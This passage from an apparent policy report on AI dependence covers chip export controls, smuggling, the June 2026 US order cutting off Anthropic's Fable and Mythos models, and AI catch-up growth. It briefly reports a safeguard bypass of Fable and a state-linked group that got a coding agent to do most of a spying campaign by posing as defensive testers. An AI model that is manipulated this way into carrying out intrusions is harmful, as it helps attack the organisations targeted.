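Some countries that mostly use other countries' models hold some of the strongest positions in the supply chain. The Netherlands depends on the United States when its officials use an American model, but nobody could make the next generation of chips for that model without Dutch machines. Belmora has nothing comparable to bargain with. Even the Netherlands would struggle to use its position against the United States, because ASML, which makes the machines, can't build them without parts from San Diego. Taiwan would also struggle, because it relies on the United States for its defence.

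Suppliers also need their customers. TSMC earned 74% of its wafer revenue in 2025 from its more advanced processes (7 nanometres and below), so Taiwan would badly damage its most important company if it stopped selling those chips abroad. China accounted for 13% of Nvidia's revenue in the financial year ending in January 2025, so refusing to sell there also meant losing revenue, though Nvidia could survive the loss. As in Hirschman's account, mutual dependence restrains both sides, but it has a much stronger effect on the side with more to lose.

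Supply cutoffs by China and the United States can do damage at different speeds. A chipmaker without gallium might have to stop production as soon as its stocks ran out, but other countries could probably build new refineries within several years. A country that can't buy advanced lithography machines can keep using its existing equipment, so the effect may be small at first. But it falls further behind with each new generation of chips, and might need more than a decade to build replacement machines.

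*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) models two great powers that profit from trading with each other while competing for influence over other countries. Each sale to the rival brings in money but may also strengthen the rival's hold on those countries. A great power may respond with containment, limiting what it sells to its rival and pressing other countries to stop buying from the rival. Belmora might then have to give up Chinese equipment to keep its American model, even if it has no quarrel with either country.

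## Denying countries chips and computing capacity

In October 2022 the United States began using its position in the chip supply chain against China by requiring licences for sales of powerful AI chips and the machines that make them. It then refused most of the applications. It has changed the rules almost every year since, often to close a loophole that Chinese buyers had found. The controls have also spread to countries the United States has no dispute with, because a chip sold to Malaysia can end up in China.

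### How a chip control works

The Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence. It measures them by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly

$$\text{TPP} = \text{trillions of operations per second} \times \text{bits in each number}$$

Nvidia's H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* puts the limit at 4,800, or 1,600 for a chip whose TPP divided by its area in square millimetres is at least 5.92. The second test makes it harder to avoid the first by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones. Nvidia's older A100, at just under 5,000, is barely over the 4,800 limit.

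An exporter that wants to sell such a chip tells the Bureau who will receive it and how they will use it. The Bureau then consults other departments, including State and Defense. Officials presume they will approve a sale to a close ally, and for most of the period since 2022 they have presumed they will refuse one to China. They judge some other sales case by case, so the result is hard to predict. The Bureau can also approve a data-centre operator in advance, so that its suppliers don't need a licence for every shipment.

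TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, so a law covering only goods that leave the United States would miss most of them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security therefore uses a "foreign direct product rule" to claim authority over foreign-made goods that depend on American software, technology or equipment. Nearly all advanced chips do, as *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025), by the law firm Gibson Dunn, points out. The Bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) extended this approach to more products. Gibson Dunn thinks the Bureau's claims over foreign goods have arguably far outpaced its ability to enforce them.

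Chip factories also have to check whose designs they are making. In 2024, a processor that TSMC had made for another customer was found in one of Huawei's AI products. Under current rules, a factory must presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a controlled data-centre chip, unless it can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the Bureau has reduced the ways some foreign designers can overcome that presumption.

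### How China gets chips anyway

Smuggling is the hardest route to measure. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips using more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is enough electricity for roughly a million H100 chips, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server and cooling.

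Some of their evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports exporting to China. This is because China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it shipped the server, so one that goes from Taiwan to China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure. Many of these are ordinary servers that need no licence, but the ones that came through Indonesia and Malaysia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000, which is the price of an AI server.

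The statistics can't show which shipments broke the law, and SemiAnalysis sells data on this subject. Still, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*). US policymakers are also examining Nvidia's dealings with a company called Megaspeed. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) puts those deals at $12 billion and reports that some of the chips may have gone to China. Huang says Nvidia complied with the controls.

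Renting chips was simpler, because a Chinese company could use them in another country without importing them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites Wall Street Journal reporting that giant data centres in Malaysia became a key source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies. Parekh calls this "legal by design".

Chinese companies could also stock up on weaker chips. After the first controls, Nvidia designed the H800 for China, with slower connections between chips to stay within the limits. The Bureau banned it a year later, in October 2023, but the chips already in China kept working. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 2,048 H800s to train the V3 model it released in December 2024.

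### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The first controls focused on China and covered advanced chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking equipment, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) recounts. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration published a worldwide plan, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which sorted countries into three groups and set how much computing power each could have.

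| Group | Members | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured | 18 allies, including Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France and Germany | Almost unlimited |
| Middle | About 120 countries, including Poland, Portugal, Switzerland, Israel, India, Brazil, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates | 790 million TPP per country for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s |
| Barred | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and about 20 others | Presumption of refusal |

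The count of 120 comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the favoured group. Gibson Dunn says Washington put countries in the middle group because it thought their governments had not yet adopted export controls like its own. These countries therefore had a reason to copy American policy towards China.

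Every middle country had the same cap, whatever its size. India could have had one H100 for about every 29,000 people, and Luxembourg one for every 14. Because the cap was measured in TPP, a country that bought faster chips would have reached it with fewer of them. A single buyer could also have imported 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence.

If Belmora had been in the middle group, its cap of 50,000 H100s over three years would have been half the number that the American company xAI installed in a single cluster in 2024. One of the two main ways to exceed the cap was for a Belmoran company to become an approved operator, after an inspection of its ownership, staff, suppliers and security. But that company would have had its own limits, which the Bureau set to stay about 12 months behind the cluster size it thought the most advanced models would need.

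The easiest way for Belmora to get more chips would have been to invite in an American cloud company, which would have owned them. An approved American operator could put up to 7% of its computing power in any one middle country, as long as it kept at least half in the United States and no more than a quarter outside the favoured group. If it owned the equivalent of a million H100s, it could have put 70,000 in Belmora. None of these would have counted towards Belmora's cap, because the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* treats approved companies' allocations as separate.

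After protests from the industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, whose caps had never applied in practice.

### The rules in late 2026

The administration promised a new system but made a series of separate decisions instead. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed the policy on China. The Bureau would consider sales of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it should refuse them.

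In May the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirmed that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licences for AI chips. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that this may have ended an 18-month gap in enforcement, although Trump officials disagreed about whether the gap had existed.

The largest change took effect on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre outside the United States if the supplier knows the data centre will provide a lot of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at a total processing performance of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, at one data centre or across several that work as a unit. Data centres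 that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Systems that recommend products or posts are exempt. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's new term for AI, describes the aim as treating remote access more like physical shipments.

Some gaps remain. A Chinese company can still build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, according to Nanos and colleagues. The threshold may also be easier to avoid for inference than for training. Training a large model takes thousands of connected chips, but a company could run copies of a finished model on a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites.

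The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Bureau sees a higher risk that chips sent there will be diverted elsewhere. American companies in those countries are exempt if the supplier files reports. The Bureau also warns that it may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or reduce their access to chips.

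These countries had almost no time to prepare. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Supermicro could not deliver existing orders, and that banks suspended loans for related projects. The framework would have capped access for all five countries, but the Bureau intended its three-year plan to make that access predictable. Under the present system, they can't easily tell whether they will get more chips or fewer.

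### What the United Arab Emirates agreed to

The United Arab Emirates (UAE) was also in the middle group, and it has done much better by bargaining. In 2025 it reached a preliminary agreement to import hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips. If these were H100s, that would be at least four times what the framework's cap would have allowed. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) moved the UAE into a group of mostly NATO members and other allies, which still excludes Israel and Saudi Arabia. Freifeld (2026) reports in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* that the UAE is the only country in this group that doesn't belong to the international export-control groups.

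In return, the UAE promised to protect sensitive American technology from diversion, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), and to implement its own export controls, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Upgrades the UAE to Favorable Export Control Status*. The Commerce Department ties the chip access to an AI agreement the two countries made in May 2025. When the White House announced that agreement, it said the UAE would also build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. G42, the UAE's leading AI company, had already begun replacing its Chinese hardware to keep its American partners.

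Squire Patton Boggs' *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* explains that the underlying licensing rules remain and that the Bureau must approve each recipient by name, although news reports described the chips as licence-free. The approved recipients include the UAE government, G42, its subsidiary Core42 and eight American companies. The UAE will have plenty of computing power for as long as Washington keeps those names on the list.

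The United States gained sales for its companies and closer ties with an ally against Iran. But Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, find it unclear what the country got in return for relaxing the chip controls. Senator Elizabeth Warren objected that the member of the UAE's royal family behind G42 had secretly bought 49% of a cryptocurrency company belonging to the Trump family. She also cited reported concerns that technology could reach China. A poorer country has much less to offer, so the UAE's success is weak evidence of what Belmora could negotiate.

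### What the controls cost China

China has far less computing power than the United States. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Pilz, Rahman and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers and China about 15%. Some of that gap would exist without export controls, because American companies have spent more on data centres. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that chip bans were a bigger problem for the company than money.

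The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. American companies have stronger models that they haven't released, so the real gap is probably wider.

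A simple calculation shows how surprising this is. If the computing power behind the best models grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the leader uses *R* times as much as the follower, then

$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

If *g* is 4 and the American advantage of five to one also applies to the largest training projects, China should be about 14 months behind. A three-month lag would correspond to an advantage of only 1.4 to one. The formula includes only computing power, so the shorter lag could come from better methods, copying American models, or smuggled and rented chips. If it comes mainly from the chips, the problem with the controls is that too many chips get past them, and the November rule could make a real difference.

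A lag in months can also hide large differences on the hardest tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe British and American government tests of Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same series, in July 2026. In one test, the most serious attack was making the target run any code the attacker chose. Kimi K3 did this in none of 41 tasks, while the best closed models succeeded in an average of 20. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary users would not have had access to that performance.

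The lag also measures only the quality of China's best model. A country needs chips for every copy it runs, so China could build a model as good as an American one and still get much less work out of it. The amount of work may matter more for economic growth than which model is better. The best case for the controls is therefore that they have limited how much AI China can use. The evidence that they have held back its best models is weaker.

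### Whether the controls sped up substitution

Keeping Nvidia out of China gives its Chinese rivals a protected market. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market for advanced chips had fallen from 95% to zero. He may overstate the loss because he wants to sell to China, and his figure can't include smuggled chips, but Nvidia's share has clearly fallen. The Chinese government has also discouraged companies from buying chips that Washington was willing to let them buy.

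Countries have paid heavily to escape this kind of dependence before. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Russia, China and even Europe, a US ally, together spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

But China may struggle to replace Nvidia. In June 2025 a senior US export official estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia makes. Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines, which are the closest thing in the supply chain to a perfect choke-point. The controls on chips therefore give China a reason to make its own, but the controls on machines make that harder. If China needs ten years or more to build its own machines, the two sets of controls could hold it back for most of that time. If it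 needs three, the United States will have given up a large market for a short delay, and helped to create a competitor that sells to the rest of the world.

### Retaliation with rare earths

China has used its own choke-points in reply. It began requiring licences for gallium and germanium exports in August 2023, and in December 2024 it banned sales of both to the United States, a day after Washington announced new chip controls. In April 2025, in response to American tariffs, it required licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. Within weeks, magnet shortages forced carmakers in several countries to stop some production lines. Many of these companies were in Europe and Japan, whose governments had not imposed the tariffs.

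In October 2025 China went further and announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export some goods if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. The rule resembled the American one on foreign-made chips. Three weeks later, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed a truce. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept the April licences in place. The United States suspended, also for a year, a rule that would have extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by those already on it.

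China had thus got the United States to give up an export control by threatening to withhold inexpensive materials. The truce shows that a country can't freely use a choke-point against a rival that has one of its own, especially if the rival's does damage sooner, as the magnet shortage did. It doesn't show that China could force Washington to drop the chip controls, which remained.

### Two earlier attempts

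From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM). Members agreed on common lists of restricted goods, and each enforced them under its own laws. The Soviet Union stayed years behind in computing and resorted to copying IBM's machines. It is hard to say how much COCOM contributed to this, because Soviet industry was also bad at turning research into products.

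Some companies in COCOM's own member countries evaded its controls. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg secretly supplied equipment that helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarine propellers. The system lasted anyway, partly because Western companies sold little to the Soviet Union and so lost little by obeying. China is a much bigger customer. COCOM's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, works by consensus and includes Russia, so it can't easily agree on strict controls. That is one reason the United States relies on claiming legal authority over foreign-made goods and on separate deals with countries such as the UAE.

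American controls on encryption failed much faster. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition, and companies usually had to sell weaker versions abroad. Many of these used 40-bit keys, which a group of ordinary computers could crack in days by trying all of the roughly 1.1 trillion possible values. But anyone could learn the stronger methods from academic papers and open-source software. Supporters of the encryption program PGP printed its source code as a book, which people abroad could legally buy and scan back into a computer. The government had dropped most of the restrictions by 2000.

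Chips are much easier to control than encryption was, because copying one takes a factory full of machines that few companies can make. But the models that people train on those chips are as easy to copy as encryption software like PGP. When a Chinese developer releases an open-weight model, trained on whatever chips it could get, people in Belmora can download it the same day.

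## Withdrawing access to a running model

Customers can't download the best closed models, so they lose access as soon as the developer switches a model off. In June 2026 an order from the US government to one company took two models offline worldwide for 18 days.

### From release to recall

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards, especially against hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few organisations that would use it to find and fix software weaknesses.

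At 5:21 pm Washington time that Friday, the company received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter required it, with immediate effect, to have a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States, or to foreigners inside the country who weren't permanent residents, including its own employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

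The government was worried about hacking. An official quoted in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* said another company had claimed it could get around the safeguards, and that Anthropic had declined to pause the release. That company was Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps within a few weeks. *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty* (Nam, 2026) cites a different explanation, reported by the news site Semafor, that officials feared a group linked to China had gained access.

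In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. As it understood the technique, someone had asked Fable to read a particular piece of software and fix any flaws, and Fable had found a few minor ones that were already known. Anthropic later reported that many weaker models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, which every other model Anthropic tested could also do.

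If Anthropic is right, withdrawing Fable kept no new abilities from attackers. But Anthropic tested only the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Officials could reasonably have worried that someone who got past the safeguards once might also reach the more dangerous abilities of Mythos. Anthropic itself says that probably no developer can make a model that nobody can trick.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which let certain "trusted partners" use Mythos again. Fable stayed off while Anthropic trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to several conditions, including proactively looking for security problems, according to a letter reported by DW. Fable returned the next day on Anthropic's own services.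 Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud waited longer.

### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department can send to tell a single company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement applies at once, without a published rule or public comment. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the department had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The letters are normally confidential, but Bloomberg published this one four days later.

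*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, describes the letter's two legal grounds. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows temporary controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation allows the department to require a licence when a product might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

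The department had never before treated the use of a running model as an export. The Biden administration's Framework for AI Diffusion would have controlled the weights of some models, but people who use Fable receive only its answers, not its weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export, as long as the foreigners received no underlying technology or source code. Those opinions were still on its website in June. The House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

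Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out the main legal difficulty. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to their home country, but only if the company has "released" it to them. Under the department's own 2016 rule, potential access doesn't count as a release, because it doesn't reveal how the technology works.

The government could answer that a foreign company might copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of doing this. But export law treats a similar case differently: showing a foreigner a finished program doesn't count as releasing its source code, even though an engineer can sometimes work backwards to the code with a lot of effort.

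Rozenshtein suggests the government could better argue that some of a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology, such as answers that help someone build tools for a cyberattack. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify banning all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to block them, which the two sides disputed. The regulation on military intelligence fits the order even less well, because it concerns a short list of countries, while the order covered all foreign use, including by civilians in Canada.

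On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a Californian start-up that makes AI tools for lawyers and has employees in Canada, sued the government, arguing that the order went beyond what Congress had authorised. The Commerce Department lifted the order a week later, so Legion regained access to Fable without having to win the case. The department hasn't renounced its reading of the law and could apply it to another model.

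### Who lost access and what it cost

Fable had been available to hundreds of millions of people. Jobs stopped partway through at businesses that had built it into their products or daily work, and Woodward and Rogoyski report that customers in allied countries had no warning and no remedy under their contracts. Companies often plan for a supplier's bankruptcy or breakdown. In this case, the law stopped a supplier that was working normally and wanted to keep serving them.

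Some customers may not have known they relied on the model. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to search their internal tools, sales platforms and programming software for anything that used either model, particularly software that switches to the newest version automatically. It also warned them not to assume they could replace Fable immediately. A bank, for example, might have to test another model before using it on customers' accounts.

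In South Korea, the order cut off people who were trying to prevent attacks. The Korea Internet & Security Agency, SK Telecom and Samsung Electronics had gained access to Mythos earlier that month, according to Nam, and lost it within days.

Nobody seems to have measured the economic loss. Legion told the court that each day without Fable was eroding its ability to survive, according to TechSpot, but it had a reason to exaggerate because it was trying to win a lawsuit. The total loss was probably small, because customers had used Fable for only three days and could return to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that the order didn't cover. Suppose an office does 10% more work with Fable than with Opus. If it switched to Opus for 18 days, it would lose about 0.5% of a year's work, plus the time spent switching. If it had no other model and its staff couldn't do the work themselves, it would lose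 about 5% of a year's work.

Belmora's tax office has used one model for ten years and let its inspectors retire, so it would be much closer to the second case. An order against that model would therefore do far more damage than the June order did, even if it lasted no longer.

### How other governments reacted

Leaders of the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, met in Evian, France, a few days after the order. Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, said the other six members were "quite annoyed and upset" (Fortune, 2026). The timing was awkward for the European Union, which was preparing to join Pax Silica, an American alliance to protect supplies of chips and minerals. A European Commission spokesperson said, "I would challenge you to find a more trusted partner than Europe" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI takes centre stage at G7*).

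France's president, Emmanuel Macron, warned that European governments couldn't build on models that someone might switch off overnight. He also tried to get access back, discussing options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and leading talks on supplying the best models through trusted partners, according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, called for Europe to build its own frontier models, secure enough computing power to develop them, and improve its efforts to attract engineers from abroad.

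Lim Jong-in, a cybersecurity professor at Korea University, was less hopeful. He told Nam that replacing American models would be extremely difficult, and that South Korea should use its strength in chip manufacturing to secure access to them instead. That is a realistic plan for a country whose companies make much of the memory in AI chips. Belmora would need to offer the US government something else it wanted.

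Many Europeans called the order a "kill switch", but Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues in *The Anthropic episode* that nobody should read it as a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. The facts mostly support this. Washington made no demands of France or South Korea, and American users lost the models too. Washington wanted Anthropic to change something, and the dispute affected other countries that had no part in it.

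This is only partly reassuring for a dependent country. The order shows that Washington can end access within hours without publishing criteria, and that being an ally gives no protection. It doesn't show that Washington would use this power to extract concessions from another government or keep allies cut off for years.

The next order could also be easier to sustain. Americans lost access in June only because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, and one of those Americans sued. Greenberg Traurig has since advised companies to identify which of their users are foreign nationals. If Anthropic and its customers can do this reliably, the government could cut off foreigners alone and would face less pressure at home to lift the order.

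The United States may also lose customers by using this power. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, claims that European and Asian buyers are now looking for less erratic suppliers, and that China's open-weight models benefit because no government can suddenly ban their use. This is plausible, but CEPA offers little evidence that customers have left. A customer thinking of leaving would have to weigh the risk of another order against using a weaker model every day.

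### When the supplier chooses its customers

Companies can also limit access on their own initiative. In April 2026, two months before the order, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was so good at hacking. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could find weaknesses in important software. About 200 institutions in 15 countries had access, according to Al Jazeera's *US export ban on Anthropic’s AI models further strains alliances* (2026).

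There is a strong case for letting software makers use Mythos Preview before everyone else. A flaw in a web browser is useful to an attacker until the browser's maker fixes it and people install the update, so a model that can find many such flaws helps whoever uses it first. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. Early access gives the makers time to fix them.

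Screening individual requests is a less reliable protection. In 2025 a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state tricked the company's coding agent by presenting its requests as defensive testing. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the agent then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations, a few of which it broke into. If Anthropic had provided the agent only to vetted organisations, the group would also have had to get past the vetting.

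The head start may not last long. Woodward and Rogoyski cite announcements from OpenAI and Meta that suggest those companies' best models can also carry out cyberattacks without supervision. Once other developers have similar models, restricting this one does little to stop attackers.

Countries outside the programme still get some of the benefit. If a Belmoran hospital uses the same operating system as an American one, it receives the same security updates. But nobody in Project Glasswing has a reason to check the software that Belmora wrote for its own courts. Belmora can't check it with Mythos unless Anthropic agrees. Anthropic has a commercial reason to say yes to respectable customers, but Belmora has no right of appeal if the company refuses.

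The June 2026 order also showed that the US government can overrule Anthropic's choices. When Mythos came back on 26 June, only a group of American organisations could use it. Even after the department dropped the licence requirement, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on expanding access to its other partners, including those abroad. South Korea's three organisations had passed the company's checks but now also needed the US government's agreement.

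### Review before release

Ten days before that order, President Trump had set up a gentler process in an executive order of 2 June, which told officials to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a secret threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify, and the government and the developer jointly choose the trusted partners who get access next (BGR, 2026).

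The review process is voluntary. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause under which nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licensing system. Anthropic still needed a licence ten days later because the Commerce Department used a different law.

Anthropic doesn't object to government control in principle. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts. He also thought the government should be able to block a dangerous model, but wanted protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The company was already fighting the Pentagon in court, so some observers suspected that the order was another punishment. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between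 Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, makes the more practical criticism that Washington used an emergency export control because it had no standard way to judge the danger and no proportionate remedy.

Other developers have since become more cautious. On 26 June one of them released its new models first to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and told officials who the partners were. It called this a short-term step. Woodward and Rogoyski cite reports that other leading developers have let the government approve customers for their most advanced systems. After seeing a competitor lose its two best products for 18 days, a company may not feel free to refuse a voluntary review.

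The White House said on 3 August that it had finished designing the process, but it didn't publish the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as a de facto licensing system. Conner couldn't tell which models the arrangement covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing a model with foreign governments.

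The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute helped to test Fable's safeguards before the June release. If American companies could no longer share unreleased models with it, British officials would not learn what a new model could do until attackers also had access to it.

There are also no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the government publish criteria based on what an organisation does. Liu also objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. She wants independent research centres to check the assessments. Even with these changes, an American agency would make the final decision, but a foreign electricity company could at least find out whether it had any chance of qualifying.

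China has its own pre-release checks, published in 2023, according to Compliance Week. It could also stop its companies from offering future models to foreigners, so switching to a model hosted in China wouldn't remove the risk of losing access.

The US rule of November 2026 on remote access applies to advanced chips, not to finished models. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also formally abolished the Biden administration's export category for model weights. A Malaysian data centre that rents chips to a Chinese company can therefore look up the limit, but a Malaysian ministry that uses an American model has no published rule to consult. The closest precedent is Lutnick's letter to Anthropic.

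## How countries fall behind without being refused access

A country can miss the growth AI brings even if every supplier is willing to sell to it. Suppose a country called Sandrey can buy the same chips and use the same models as its neighbours, but its firms still find people cheaper than machines, so they automate years later. Sandrey could also lose existing income if its foreign customers start using AI instead of Sandrian workers.

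### Why low wages delay automation

A firm automates a task once a machine costs less than the worker. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an essay from a philanthropic funder, describes a hypothetical robot that replaces one worker and costs $50,000 a year to own and run. The robot would save an employer $15,000 a year in Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, but would add $48,000 a year to an employer's costs in Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, where the worker costs $2,000.

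The robot will get cheaper, though. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind the essay, models what happens when machine costs fall at a steady rate everywhere. If they halve every three years, the robot's cost dropped below the Seattle wage about a year ago and will reach the Lilongwe wage in about 14 years, so Lilongwe would automate the job about 15 years after Seattle.

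That delay is probably too long, because the firm cares about the cost of the work rather than the wage. A Malawian accountant may earn a thirtieth of what a Seattle accountant earns but also process fewer accounts, so the cost per account differs by much less than the wage. If workers in Lilongwe do a third as much work, one robot replaces three workers who together cost $6,000, and the delay shrinks to about ten years.

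Latham-Proença's general formula for the adoption lag is

$$D = h \times \log_2 R$$

where *D* is the lag in years, *h* is the number of years machine costs take to halve, and *R* is how many times worse the ratio of machine costs to labour costs is in the poor country. The logarithm counts how many times machine costs must halve to make up for that disadvantage. If *R* is 10, they must halve about 3.3 times, which takes ten years when *h* is 3. Nobody has measured *R* directly. Latham-Proença mainly uses the formula as a check, to see what a ten-year lag would imply about costs.

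*R* rises with anything that makes machines expensive or less useful locally, such as tariffs, unreliable electricity, a shortage of dollars or a lack of engineers. Interest rates can also have a large effect. Suppose a machine costs $100,000 and loses $10,000 of its value each year. Interest and wear cost a firm $15,000 a year if it borrows at 5%, and $30,000 if it borrows at 20%. The higher rate doubles *R* and so adds three years to the lag.

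The formula leaves out differences in what countries produce. Banking, law and software make up much of the US economy, and AI is better at that work than at the farming and mining that Mali relies on. Even if machines cost the same in both countries, AI would at first automate more work in the United States.

### How a delay becomes a gap

A country that stays a fixed number of years behind the leading economies can still fall further behind them in income when they speed up. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists thirty seconds apart, where the distance between them grows once the leader starts going downhill.

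To measure the gap, Latham-Proença compares a poor country that adopts AI late with the same country adopting it at once. In the central scenario, machines take over all remaining human tasks in the frontier economy within 15 years, and its growth rises from 2% a year to 18%. The poor country's growth eventually rises by the same 16 percentage points, but ten years later. Once both versions of the country have received the full boost,

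$$\frac{\text{income without the delay}}{\text{income with the delay}} = e^{B \times D}$$

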